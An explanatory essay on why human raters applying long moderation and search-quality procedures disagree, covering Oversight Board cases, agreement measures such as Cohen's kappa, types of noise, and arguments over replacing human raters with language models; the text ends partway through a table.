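# Labelling Subjective Cases Under Long Written Procedures: Why Human Raters Disagree and Whether Language Models Can Replace Them

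## Applying a long written procedure to cases that call for judgement

Many organisations employ people to sort large numbers of cases according to a document. Social media companies have teams who decide whether a post counts as harassment, and Google has contractors who grade how well a web page answers a search. Here, *written procedure* means any such document, whether it is called a policy, guidelines, a codebook or a standard operating procedure. A *rater* is a person who applies it. An *item* is one post, page or conversation, and a *label* is the answer the rater gives, such as "remove" or "keep".

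Raters often disagree even when they follow the same rules. A language model can now read the same rules and item and return a label, which makes it a *model rater*. Whether an organisation should give this work to a model depends partly on how much room the rules leave for judgement and on what reported agreement between two raters means.

### One comment, from report to appeal

In January 2021 a Facebook user in Russia posted pictures and a video of protests in support of the imprisoned opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Over several comments, another user argued that the Moscow protesters were schoolchildren and mentally "slow". An elderly user who had been at the St Petersburg protest replied and called the critic a "cowardly bot". The critic reported that comment for bullying and harassment. The Oversight Board, an independent body that hears appeals against Facebook's content decisions,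 describes these events in its ruling *Pro-Navalny protests in Russia*.

Facebook's public rules barred users from targeting private adults with "negative character or ability claims" if the target reported them. A rater therefore had to decide whether the critic was a private person, whether the critic had reported the comment, and whether the words were a negative character claim. The public rules did not define that last term, but longer, non-public guidelines for moderators did. The definition covered terms that attack a person's "mental or moral qualities" and excluded claims solely about what the person had done. Some regional teams also kept lists of doubtful words. Facebook decided that "cowardly" met the definition and "bot" did not, and it removed the comment.

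Some labels then go through a quality check. Meta, Facebook's parent company, regularly audits a sample of its reviewers' decisions, according to its *Helping reviewers make the right calls* (2024). TSPA's *Content Moderation Quality Assurance*, a guide from the field's professional association, describes two common methods. In the first, a colleague or a dedicated quality team reviews a sample of previously decided items again. In the second, the team adds items with settled answers to the ordinary queue and checks whether reviewers handle them correctly. The second method gives the team full control over what it tests, but the planted items must look exactly like real ones, and old examples may not resemble what reviewers are seeing now.

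Audits cover only a sample, so people whose comments are removed usually have to appeal to get a second review. The protester appealed, and Facebook reviewed the comment within four minutes and reached the same answer. The protester then went to the Oversight Board, which agreed that the removal fitted the rule but ordered Facebook to restore the comment. The Board did not dispute that the critic was a private individual or that "cowardly" could be a negative character claim. It objected to the rule because it left out the political argument around the word and the critic's own insults. Facebook said that it balances speech against safety when it drafts the rules, so that moderators can decide on the single piece of content in front of them.

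Labels can be consistent without being valid. *Consistency* means giving the same label to the same item, or to items alike in every respect that the procedure counts. Facebook's two reviews of the comment were consistent. *Validity* is how well labels capture what the procedure's owner means to measure. The Board found that the removal did not serve the company's own stated values, and re-checking the comment against the rule, however carefully, would not have exposed that problem.

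Software settles many reports without human review and passes on those it cannot settle. Meta's *How review teams work* (2024) gives bullying as an example of what it passes on, since so much depends on the relationship between the people involved. Reviewers with the right language and subject knowledge work through a queue of such posts and can escalate the hardest to policy specialists. But in the Oversight Board's September 2026 case *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*, a Scottish councillor and another person had reported a fake video of the councillor as harassment, and Meta's systems did not prioritise the post for human review. Both people appealed, but nobody at Meta looked at it until the Board raised the case.

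A mistaken label does less harm in search rating than in moderation, where it can take down someone's comment. *Explaining Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (Rijo, 2026) describes about 16,000 raters, all employed by outside vendors, who must study Google's manual and pass a test on it. They grade each page for quality and each result for how well it meets the searcher's need. Google then pools the grades across many queries into a score from 0 to 100, so one mistaken label usually has little effect on the average, and no single rating can move a page up or down in the search results.

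### How long the rules are, and why they grow

In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) counted the words in four platforms' moderation policies as background to an experiment on model raters. They separated the short descriptions of each label from the reasons behind the rules and from the detailed instructions for enforcing them.

| Platform | Total words | Share that is enforcement detail |
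|---|---|---|
| Meta | 26,298 | 81% |
| TikTok | 10,643 | 55% |
| X | 9,412 | 67% |
| Bluesky | 3,014 | 40% |

At 250 words a minute, Meta's policy takes an hour and three quarters to read. Word counts of published policies probably understate how much text raters work from. Bluesky does not publish the rules its human moderators use, so Majumdar and colleagues substituted those of Hive, the software service that automates some of Bluesky's labels. In the Navalny case, the deciding definition was in a document that Facebook's users could not see.

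Google's manual for search raters is even longer. The current edition, *General Guidelines* (2025), is dated 11 September 2025 and has 182 pages, though many of them contain worked examples with pictures of web pages.

Written procedures usually grow long because policy teams add to them after hard cases. When two reviewers disagree or an appeal succeeds, someone has to rule on the case. The policy team then adds a definition, an exception or an example so that the next reviewer to meet a similar post reaches the same answer. Of the six recommendations that the Oversight Board attached to the Navalny ruling, five would lengthen Facebook's rules. For example, they asked for separate definitions of bullying and harassment, and for illustrations of content on either side of the line. Meta has to respond to such recommendations but does not have to adopt them, and the Board continues to issue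 them. The Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* records that in 2026, after two cases about videos of sexual harassment on public transport in India and Brazil, the Board wanted wider exceptions and clearer guidance for reviewers. Meta's own audits also tend to lengthen the rules, because Meta uses them to find gaps in its policies.

The manual has not grown steadily, however. Google's raters were already using a 161-page text in 2013, by Rijo's account, so it has gained only 21 pages since then. It also shrank for a while. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Updates Search Quality Raters Guidelines On July 28th* (2022) gives 175 pages for 2020, 172 for 2021 and 167 for 2022. Most of the later increase came in the January 2025 edition, when Google added definitions of several kinds of spam and its first definition of generative AI. Because Google cuts text as well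 as adding it, page counts understate how much of the manual it has rewritten.

### Why frontline reviewers have little discretion

Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025), in *CoPE*, explain why large platforms mostly write long policies instead of short ones that rely on reviewers' judgement. Specialists who understand a company's priorities can judge unusual cases on their merits, but they work slowly and can reach only a tiny fraction of decisions. Frontline reviewers and automated classifiers make nearly all the rest. When hundreds or thousands of reviewers are free to interpret a policy, they treat similar posts differently. Engineers train the classifiers to predict reviewers' decisions, so these inconsistencies also make the training data noisier. Policy teams therefore write "black and white codes" that call for as little personal judgement as possible, add text for each new edge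 case, and tell reviewers when to escalate.

Chakrabarti and Willner work for Zentropi, the company behind the model that the paper introduces, and they have an interest in presenting review as the mechanical application of text. But Meta's own account supports them. In the Oversight Board's 2025 case *Poem About Political Protest in Argentina*, Meta defends its general refusal to let frontline reviewers work out what a speaker intended. "Divining intent" for hate speech, it says, "invites subjectivity, bias, and inequitable enforcement". Reviewers may consider intent when it is plain from the content itself.

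The same case shows the drawback. An Instagram user had posted a poem as eight images, criticising Argentina's government and public indifference to its effects on vulnerable groups. The second image contained two slurs, one for gay men and one for trans women. No user reported the post. Meta's software picked out the second image and sent it to a reviewer, who could not see the other seven and decided that it broke the rule on hateful conduct. A second reviewer upheld the removal. Meta's policy experts read the whole poem only after the Oversight Board had selected the case. They then restored the image, reasoning that the poet was using the slurs to condemn hostility towards the people they describe. The Board blamed both the missing images and the guidance that keeps reviewers from using context to determine intent. It thought either alone would have led to the wrong result.

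Google's instructions contain a milder form of the same tension. Google tells raters to base their ratings on its guidelines and examples, not on their opinions, preferences, religious beliefs or political views. In the next sentence, it tells them to always use their "best judgment".

### What makes a case subjective

An item is *subjective under a given procedure* when raters who have all the relevant facts, understand the text and apply it carefully can still choose different labels because the text leaves an evaluation to them. This definition is narrower and more useful than the common use of "subjective" to mean only that a case is difficult.

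Under this definition, the disagreement between the reviewers and the experts does not by itself make the Argentine poem a subjective case, since the reviewers had one image and the experts had eight. TSPA classifies mistakes caused by missing information as technical errors, a separate category from wrongful removals, missed violations and actions under the wrong policy. A reviewer who misreads a post or forgets an exception on page 90 has also made an ordinary mistake.

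The fake video of the councillor is a better example. It showed her welcoming refugees even if they commit rape. Meta took this as an allegation about some refugees, which its rules allowed. A majority of the Oversight Board took it as an allegation about refugees as a group, which the rules forbid. A minority thought the post targeted the councillor's supposed views and was not hate speech. Everyone had the same video and policy, and the Board had time to deliberate, but the policy did not settle how to interpret the statement.

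Under this definition, whether an item is subjective also depends on the procedure. If Facebook's rules had listed "cowardly" as a word that always counts as a negative character claim, a reviewer could have labelled the Navalny comment without evaluating the word. The comment would then not have been subjective under that procedure, though the Board would have had the same complaint about the result.

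In some projects, raters' evaluations are meant to vary. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish two ways of collecting labels. Under the *prescriptive* approach, the organisation writes one belief into the guidelines and asks raters to apply it whatever their own views. Under the *descriptive* approach, it encourages raters to give their own views, so the labels record what different people believe. A company needs descriptive labels to learn which jokes its users find offensive, but prescriptive ones to enforce a harassment rule. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) uses a content moderation system as its example of a prescriptive task.

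Whether a project is descriptive or prescriptive determines what a disagreement between raters means. In a descriptive project, two raters who disagree may both have done exactly what the organisation asked, and forcing them to agree would destroy the information it wanted. In a prescriptive project, the organisation wants one answer, so a disagreement means that a rater made a mistake or that the written procedure left something open. Röttger and colleagues recommend that dataset builders explicitly aim for one approach and document which they chose. Otherwise, nobody can tell later whether low agreement was a fault.

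Google's search ratings are partly prescriptive, because raters must set their own opinions aside. But Google also asks them to represent the people of their region and to draw on their experience as ordinary web users there. Raters therefore have to estimate other people's reactions, which they cannot look up in the 182 pages of instructions.

### Reference labels

An organisation scores raters against a *reference label*, also called a gold label, which is the label it treats as correct. Experts may set this label, or the organisation may use the majority label from a *panel* of raters who label the item independently. Majumdar and colleagues combined the two methods by having two team members independently label each of 4,000 Bluesky posts and a third settle the disagreements.

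The reference label for a subjective item records a decision that somebody had the authority to make, and another method might have produced a different label. For the Argentine poem, a vote among the frontline reviewers would have set the label to "remove", by two votes to none, while Meta's experts would have set it to "keep". A rater or model that left the poem up would be marked wrong under the reviewers' label and right under the experts'.

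### Measuring agreement

Agreement between raters is easier to measure than correctness because it needs no reference label. The simplest measure is the share of items on which two raters give the same label. This measure is misleading when one label is much more common than the other, as is usual in moderation. When Majumdar and colleagues drew 1,000 Bluesky posts at random, their raters judged only 2.7% unsafe. Someone who marked every post safe without reading any would have agreed with the reference labels 97.3% of the time.

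An *agreement coefficient* corrects for this by measuring how much raters agree beyond what chance would produce. The best known coefficient for two raters is Cohen's kappa. Suppose raters A and B label the same 100 posts. Each flags 10 as violations, including 5 that both flag.

| | B flags | B does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flags | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| A does not flag | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

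They agree on 5 + 85 = 90 posts, so their raw agreement is 0.90. Now imagine that each rater still flags 10% of posts but picks them at random. Both would flag the same post with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and both would pass it with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Chance alone would therefore produce agreement of 0.82. Kappa is the agreement achieved above chance, divided by the most that anyone could achieve above chance:

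kappa = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.08 / 0.18 ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The 0.44 describes these two raters better than the 90% does, because they both flagged only five of the 15 posts that at least one of them flagged.

Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to any number of raters and can be used when some raters have not labelled some items. Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected if all the labels were shuffled among the items. For the two raters above, it is 0.45, almost the same as kappa. Alpha can also weight disagreements by size. That suits a scale like Google's, where a split between High and Highest matters less than one between Lowest and Highest.

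Several pass marks for these numbers are in use. On a widely used scale that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977, 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" agreement and anything higher is "almost perfect", though they conceded that the divisions were arbitrary. Majumdar and colleagues describe a kappa of 0.813 between their two raters as substantial, although it falls in the "almost perfect" range on the 1977 scale.

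Kappa is also hard to interpret because it depends on the mix of items as well as on the raters. Suppose two raters each catch 90% of real violations and wrongly flag 5% of everything else, with independent errors. If half of the posts are violations, their kappa is 0.72. If only 2.7% are violations, as in the random Bluesky sample, it drops to 0.28, although their raw agreement rises from 86% to 90%. Kappa drops because false alarms now make up most of what they flag, and the two raters seldom wrongly flag the same post. About 30% of all 4,000 posts in the Bluesky benchmark were unsafe, because the team deliberately included many that the platform had already moderated and others that resembled them, so a kappa measured on the full benchmark would not carry over to live traffic.

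Measured agreement also depends on the coefficient. Gwet's AC1, designed to work better when one label is rare, estimates chance agreement differently and gives 0.88 for the two raters in the table, twice their kappa. Majumdar and colleagues use kappa for their human raters and AC1 for comparing models with one another, so readers cannot compare the two sets of figures directly.

None of these coefficients measures whether the shared answer was right, so the two reviewers who removed the Argentine poem would count as agreeing. How much agreement is enough also depends on how the labels are used. Google can average over thousands of ratings, while the poet lost an image and received a strike because of one reviewer's label.

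## Three views on who should do the labelling

People on all sides of the debate over using language models as raters mostly accept that written procedures are long, that human raters often label the same case differently, and that reviewing abusive posts all day harms some of the people who do it. They disagree about how much a written rule can settle and whether a rater does anything more than apply it.

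### Replacing the team

Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, make the fullest recent case for replacing human raters with language models. Both work for Cisco AI Defense, which sorts chatbot conversations into categories of harm for its customers. It needs reference labels to train and test its filters, and they argue that models should produce those labels.

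They argue first that a definition of one or two sentences leaves gaps, which raters fill from the habits of their team and models fill from their training data. Iyer (2024), in *Transcript*, reproduces a talk in which Dave Willner, who helped write Facebook's first content rules and now works at Zentropi, describes an early case. Willner recalled that when Facebook first outsourced the review of nudity to India, its rules listed particular things to remove and ended with a catch-all for anything else sexually explicit. The moderators began taking down photos of people kissing and holding hands.

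Cisco had three definitions of harassment: a two-paragraph public description, a workbook for its human reviewers, and a prompt inside its software. They contradicted one another on questions such as whether criticism of a public figure's professional performance counts. Berlin and Swanda describe debating and resolving each contradiction, then merging the definitions into one document of more than 300 lines, which they call a *constitution*. It gives the elements that harassment requires, the steps for deciding a case, the boundaries with neighbouring categories, and worked examples. They say each rule is there because some boundary case would be undecided without it. The document is among the most extreme examples of what Röttger and colleagues call prescriptive labelling.

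On this view, people cannot work from a text like that because it contains more than a rater can hold in mind while judging a conversation, and the rater has to apply a similar text for every other category. Raters therefore fall back on rules of thumb and intuition. In the talk that Iyer published, Willner put the practical limit at five or six pages, because most people cannot use a hundred-page document to make a thousand decisions a day. He said reviewers read the rules once, consult them a couple of times, and then work from a rough memory until a manager objects.

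Meta's policy would fill about 50 pages. Majumdar and colleagues call the mental load of such policies "unsustainable" for human moderators, though they do not measure it. If Willner is right, many of the exceptions that policy teams add after hard cases never affect a decision.

A model can process the whole procedure with every item, and it does not get tired or bored. When a rule is revised, a model can apply the new version from the next item onwards, while a human team has to learn it first. The team also has to keep teaching the existing rules to new staff. Willner said that staff on Airbnb's outsourced trust and safety teams stayed about nine months on average. Berlin and Swanda consider it too expensive to retrain every group of raters each time a constitution changes.

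A model could apply a badly written rule with perfect consistency, so none of this yet shows that the labels are what the owner wants. Berlin and Swanda try to address this by revising the text. They give the same constitution to models from different companies and look for conversations on which the models disagree. Models from one family share biases, so agreement among them is weak evidence that the text is clear. They treat each disagreement as a sign that the text is incomplete. A model traces it to a passage and drafts a change, and a person accepts, edits or rejects the draft. Over many rounds, the owner's rulings build up in the document. Berlin and Swanda report that three models reading a constitution gave unanimous labels more often than three people reading the same one.

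Willner offered more direct evidence about what a policy's owner wants, since he was close to being one as OpenAI's head of trust and safety. Within a week or two of first trying GPT-4 for moderation, he and a few engineers had it matching his own decisions more than 90% of the time. But he did not say which items they used, and the figure means little unless we know how many were hard.

Willner argued that a model's biases stay the same long enough for engineers to study and correct them, whereas a workforce that turns over every nine months brings in a new set of biases each time. In effect, he would accept some *bias* (error that leans the same way across judgements) in exchange for less *noise* (unwanted variation between judgements that ought to be the same).

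Cost is also part of the case. Majumdar and colleagues paid between $26 and $49 to have one of Google's Gemini models label the 4,000 posts in their benchmark, depending on how much of the policy they included. The upper figure works out to about 1.2 cents a label, or around $12 million for a billion labels. Chakrabarti and colleagues argue that large general models are too expensive for platforms that make billions of decisions a day. They propose a specialised model small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card.

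Willner considers the change morally urgent because the work harms reviewers, an argument Berlin and Swanda do not make. He compared improving reviewers' pay and breaks to designing a better radiation suit for a job a robot could do. He expected outsourcing firms to lose jobs but did not think this was bad in itself if the jobs were dangerous. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, criticizes automation but counts relief for moderators as its main benefit. EFF adds that the people who label material to train the models face a similar strain, so some of the harm moves to other workers.

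### Keeping people

Critics doubt that any text can do what a constitution is supposed to do. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) draws on hermeneutics, the study of interpretation, and argues that a clear rule can still leave open which facts of a case matter, how broadly to read the rule, and how to weigh it against another. Adding more rules does not remove the problem, because someone still has to decide which one takes precedence when two conflict and what to do when none clearly applies.

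Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, illustrate this with raters choosing the best chatbot reply to a user who feels tired and cannot concentrate. The raters have three principles: be accurate, refer people to experts, and reduce anxiety. A rater who puts reducing anxiety first picks a different reply from one who puts accuracy first, though both have followed the principles. Buyl and colleagues compare raters to judges, using the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's distinction between rules, which either apply or do not, and principles, which a judge must weigh against each other.

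Both papers are about short lists of broad principles for training chatbots, so their argument has less force against a 300-line document that says how to resolve particular conflicts. It keeps some force, because Berlin and Swanda concede that in some conversations two provisions of the same constitution point to different labels. But the argument does not show that people should do the labelling. Buyl and colleagues hold that human and model raters both exercise discretion where the principles do not settle a case, and they ask for a way to examine that discretion. They see an extra danger in models, because a deployed model can repeat one questionable reading across millions of cases at once, whereas courts develop precedents slowly, with chances for correction.

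The case for people therefore also depends on their judgements of the open cases being valuable in some way. Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, found value in the disagreement itself. They asked crowds of raters which relation a sentence expressed between two medical terms. Every rater chose "treats" for a sentence calling antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus. Another sentence said that with antibiotics in short supply during the Second World War, people used DDT against the insects that carry typhus. Some raters chose "treats" for this sentence and others chose "prevents". Their disagreement was informative because the sentence only hints at what antibiotics do. A single reference label would have hidden this difference between the two sentences.

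Aroyo and Welty also disputed the belief that detailed guidelines help. In their experience, more precise guidelines removed disagreement by forcing raters to choose labels they might not think valid. Their example came from a 2002 project whose guidelines required raters to assume that geographic relations do not change. For a sentence in which Monica Lewinsky "came here to get away from the chaos in the nation's capital", raters had to record that she was located in the capital, which increased agreement but was wrong on any ordinary reading.

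This directly challenges the case for replacing human raters, since a constitution is a very detailed guideline. Berlin and Swanda reply that their labels are prescriptive, so any remaining disagreement shows a gap in the text, not a legitimate difference of opinion. The reply is partly right. A company can decide what counts as harassment, whereas a sentence about Lewinsky has a meaning that the guidelines did not create. But the company wrote its definition for a purpose, and a label can follow the definition yet defeat that purpose. The Oversight Board thought this had happened with the "cowardly bot" comment.

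Plank (2022) introduced the phrase *human label variation* in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, preferring "variation" because "disagreement" suggests that only one rater can be right. Labels can vary because an item is ambiguous or has several acceptable answers, because a rater is unsure, or because raters hold different views. Plank distinguishes this variation from errors, such as slips of attention, but concedes that telling variation from error remains an open problem. This matters because a team that keeps all its raters' labels will also keep their mistakes.

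Some variation also comes from who the raters are. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers, reports evidence that raters are more likely to flag hate speech when it targets their own racial group. Munir and colleagues fear that model raters will replace many human perspectives with one, and that later models will then train on labels that earlier models approved. Both they and Willner are describing a single, stable bias, which is easier to find than the shifting biases of a workforce but pushes every label in the same direction until somebody finds it.

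### Deliberation and accountability

Two further arguments for keeping people do not depend on whether their labels are better. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, 2026) describes moderation as a way for a community to govern itself, and applying rules is only one part of that. Moderators discuss awkward cases, members appeal, and the rules change as the community's sense of what is acceptable changes. The paper considers what happens to these practices under "policy-as-prompt" moderation, in which an organisation gives its rules to a general-purpose model as an instruction.

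Their argument is clearest for a volunteer-run forum. A volunteer who applies a rule to a difficult post uses knowledge of the members and their history, and also adds to it. When moderators discuss the post, they may find that the rule no longer fits, and they can then rewrite it. If a model applies the rule instead, the members can still write rules, but they gradually lose the experience that helped them see which rules needed changing. They may also start wording rules to suit the model. Some will keep the prompt secret because they fear users will find ways around it, but then the other members can't see the rules in force. The developer's instructions to the model also take priority over the prompt, so the community no longer has final control over its own rules.

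On large platforms, policy specialists draft rules, test them with moderators and outside experts, and then adjust them, ideally in dialogue with users. Neumann and colleagues worry that this work will be reduced to writing a single text for a machine.

Berlin and Swanda's method also revises rules by looking at cases, and arguably keeps the deliberation while removing only the drudgery, but it selects those cases by looking for disagreement between models. If every model reads a rule the same way and users would object to the result, the method misses the problem. In the Navalny case, only the appeal to the Oversight Board exposed the fault in the rule. Berlin and Swanda say that disagreement between models may not be enough to bring up rare cases, and that the method may need other ways of finding them.

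The argument from deliberation is weaker for reviewers employed by large companies than for volunteers on a forum. Frontline reviewers at a company like Meta do not rewrite the policy among themselves, so replacing them would not end a practice of self-government, as it would on a volunteer forum. The policy team would still lose some feedback about which rules cause trouble.

Accountability is a separate matter. People who lose a post or an account should be able to contest the decision, which is useful only if someone can consider the objection and answer for the result. Models cannot take responsibility for what they produce. Neumann and colleagues conclude that models should only assist human decisions or supplement human deliberation. EFF makes similar recommendations to companies and lawmakers. It wants automation to "help, not replace, human moderators", for instance by flagging and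 prioritising posts. It also wants users to be able to supply context when they appeal, and human moderators to decide those appeals promptly.

In *Platforms on the hook?*, Vargas Penagos (2025) finds that EU legislation sets basic requirements for human involvement in automated moderation, and argues that these should be interpreted in light of human rights standards.

The argument is strong for appeals, but it less clearly covers every first decision. People removed the Argentine poem, but Meta had to answer to the Oversight Board for the removal, and a company can answer for a model's labels in the same way. To rule out models for first decisions, Neumann and colleagues need the stronger claim that a person should make the original judgement even when a company answers for it. They could point out that most users never reach a body like the Board, and that appeals to the company can go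 unread, as they did over the faked councillor video. But that is a reason to make human appeals easier to get, whoever makes the first decision. The argument hardly applies to search rating, where a single label has so little effect.

Willner thought models would improve accountability in one respect, because a model can give reasons for every label and cite the rule it applied, whereas a reviewer who made a thousand decisions yesterday usually cannot explain one of them today. He claimed only that these reasons help a policy team find and fix a faulty instruction, not that they reveal the model's real reasoning. They might also help users. Tech Policy Press' *Researchers Explore the Use of LLMs for Content Moderation* describes research in which participants played users whose posts had been removed. Participants thought less of language models than of people as moderators, but models could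 build trust by explaining decisions and guiding users through them. An explanation does not settle who will reconsider a decision that the user thinks is wrong.

### Dividing the work

Meta has chosen to split the work. In March, it announced that it would deploy more advanced AI systems over the next few years and rely less on outside vendors (Meta, 2026). Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture as a supplier of its moderators and reports that Meta was testing tools built on large language models. The OECD's *Meta Replaces Human Content Moderators with AI, Raising Rights Concerns* (2026) lists a June headline reporting that AI had replaced half of Meta's human reviews, so the change seems to have been quick.

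Meta divides the work between AI, which it values for scale and consistency, and people, whom it values for judgement. It assigns to AI the repetitive review of graphic content, along with areas such as drug sales and scams, where offenders keep changing their tactics. Its experts write the policies, train and evaluate the systems, and make the riskiest decisions, such as those on appeals against disabled accounts and reports to law enforcement.

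The plan also depends on Meta being able to tell when a model is ready. According to *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta compares each system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, and deploys the system only when it consistently performs better than existing methods. Staff then track its accuracy and watch for unexpected changes. Meta reports gains from early tests. This comparison treats experienced reviewers' decisions as reference labels, so it can show that a model has learned to apply the policy as they do, but it can't reveal mistakes they share with the model.

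Dividing the work between models and specialists is appealing. Even Chakrabarti and colleagues, who are building a replacement for frontline reviewers, think a tiny fraction of items are worth a specialist's careful examination. If models handled the rest, specialists could spend their time on items where judgement makes a difference, and far fewer people would have to look at graphic material.

But someone or something has to pick out the hard cases before anyone has examined them closely. Nobody treated the Argentine poem or the "cowardly bot" comment as a hard case until the Oversight Board took it up. A model that is confidently wrong about an item will not send it to a person. The division therefore depends on audits and appeals to catch what the sorting misses, and on auditors being willing to overrule the model. Munir and colleagues doubt that they will be, because checkers tend to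 accept a machine's plausible suggestions.

### Where the views conflict

Those who favour replacing human raters still see work for people. Berlin and Swanda want a human to be responsible for deciding what each category should mean and to sort through the cases on which models disagree. Willner expected more jobs in overseeing the systems. On the other side, neither EFF nor Neumann and colleagues would ban models from moderation. The table shows who would do each part of the work.

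| Task | Replace the team | Divide the work | Keep people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the rules | A person decides what they mean; a model drafts the text | Policy experts | Specialists or community members, through discussion |
| Routine labels | Models | Models, once they pass tests | People, with help from models |
| Hard cases | Models; where they disagree, a person amends the rules | People | People, through discussion |
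| Appeals | Not discussed | People, at least for disabled accounts | People |

People write the rules under all three views, which differ on who should handle routine labels, hard cases and appeals. For hard cases, advocates of replacing human raters would have a person write a ruling into the rules once and let models apply it to every similar item. Under the other two views, a person would judge each hard item directly.

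Berlin and Swanda do not discuss appeals because they use their labels to build and test filters, so no user is waiting for a decision. An organisation that borrows their argument for enforcement has to address appeals itself. Meta says that users can still appeal when it acts on their content, but it does not promise in either announcement that a person will decide an appeal over a single removed post, which EFF would require.

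Part of this dispute is about values. No experiment can show whether someone who loses a post is owed a human answer. Most of the other premises are claims about how people and models behave, and the choice between the three views depends heavily on the answers to these questions:

- How much of the disagreement between human raters is error? If most of it comes from forgotten rules and tired reviewers, removing it costs nothing. If much of it reflects ambiguous items or differences between groups, a single consistent label hides something the organisation may need to know.
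- Do models actually follow a long written procedure, including the exceptions deep in the text? Being able to take in 300 lines is not the same as applying them, and the case for replacement relies on models doing better than people here.
- Does a model give the same label when someone runs it again, rewords the prompt or installs a new version? Willner's hope of studying one fixed set of biases depends on it.
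- When models agree with one another, or with experienced reviewers, how much does that say about whether the labels are right?
- Can people who check a model's work catch its errors, including the confident ones on items that look routine? Meta's division of work needs them to, and so does any plan that relies on models to assist human decisions.

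## Why people given the same rules disagree, and how much of it is error

When two raters label the same post differently, one may be stricter than the other, they may care about different features of the post, or one may be tired. In *Noise*, Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein treat these as separate kinds of noise. Each kind needs a different remedy, and only some of the variation comes from mistakes.

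### Level, pattern and occasion noise

Sibony and Sunstein explain the three kinds of noise with two judges who sentence the same ten defendants. If one judge's average sentence is longer, the difference is *level noise*. The judges would also rank the ten cases differently, because a judge who is generally lenient may be harsh when the victim was vulnerable. This is *pattern noise*, which Sibony and Sunstein think is often the largest of the three. A judge in a hurry may also pass a sentence she would not have passed the day before, which is *occasion noise*.

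The variances of the three add up:

total noise variance = level variance + stable pattern variance + occasion variance

The book's formula has only two terms, level noise and pattern noise. *Precision in the Face of Noise* (Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes, 2024) explains that the formula counts occasion noise as part of pattern noise. Separating occasion noise from the rest of pattern noise is more useful here, because a rater's passing moods and settled habits are different problems.

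Suppose three raters score the same large set of posts for harm on a ten-point scale, and their average scores are 4, 5 and 6. The mean of those averages is 5, so the level variance is

((4 − 5)² + (5 − 5)² + (6 − 5)²) / 3 ≈ 0.67

If the stable pattern variance is 1.0 and the occasion variance is 0.5, the total is 2.17. A manager who coached all three raters until each averaged exactly 5 would remove 0.67 of that, or 31%. The typical size of the noise, which is the square root of the variance, would fall only from 1.47 to 1.22. The three raters would still disagree about which posts were worst, but comparing their averages would not show it.

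An organisation can measure its noise with a *noise audit*, in which many people independently judge the same cases. strategy+business' *How noisy is your company?* (2021) reports on one that two of the book's authors ran at an insurance company. Underwriters' prices for identical policies differed by a median of 55%, and claims adjusters' payouts for identical claims by a median of 43%. The authors also asked 828 senior executives in various industries how much variation they would expect between experts, and the median answer was 10%. One executive estimated that the underwriting noise cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year, because the company lost customers when it quoted too high and lost money when it quoted too low.

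An audit in which each person judges each case once can show who is strict and who is lenient, but it can't separate stable pattern noise from occasion noise, because nobody judges the same case twice.

In *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment*, Ward, Jones and Bornmann (2026) compared level and pattern noise in 239,521 ratings by 12,649 biomedical experts on H1 Connect, a site where experts recommend published papers as Good, Very good or Exceptional. The experts can also tag a paper, for instance as a new finding or as good for teaching. Differences in severity accounted for 11.5% of the variance in ratings. Differences in how each expert's ratings related to the tags, which Ward and colleagues treat as pattern noise, accounted for 49.5%. The papers and the journals they appeared in accounted for 7%. When the researchers shuffled the tag data at random,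 the 49.5% fell to 0.6%, so the pattern was not just an artefact of a flexible statistical model. On these figures, making every expert equally severe would remove less than a fifth of the variance that came from the experts.

A moderation team would probably look less extreme. Experts on the site choose which papers to recommend, so the papers differ little in quality. Each paper received only about 1.2 ratings on average, which makes it hard to tell a paper's merit from its reader's taste. The same expert chose both the tags and the grade, so the tags may partly repeat the opinion they are supposed to explain. The guidance consisted of short descriptions of the three grades, which leave far more to personal taste than Meta's policy does.

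### Asking the same person twice

The direct way to measure occasion noise is to have raters label items again once they have forgotten their first answers. Researchers seldom do this. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) cites a survey of more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers, of which 56 reported such a check.

Three projects that did relabel items asked for quite different judgements. *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (Sanders, Kriz and colleagues, 2022) introduced SQUID-E, a set of video frames. Raters said how confident they were, from 0% to 100%, that a frame came from a video of, say, a wedding. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts, 2025) had people score texts from 0 (fully objective) to 100 (fully subjective). *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2026)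 asked 25 people to spot 20 techniques of social influence, such as flattery, in written dialogues.

| Items | Gap before relabelling | Agreement with own first labels | Agreement between raters | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video frames | 5 months | 0.788 | 0.673 | Rank correlation |
| Estonian texts, mostly disputed ones | 4 months | 0.579 and 0.419 | 0.678 in the second round | Correlation |
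| Dialogues | 2 to 4 weeks | 0.442 | 0.319, then 0.327 | Krippendorff's alpha |

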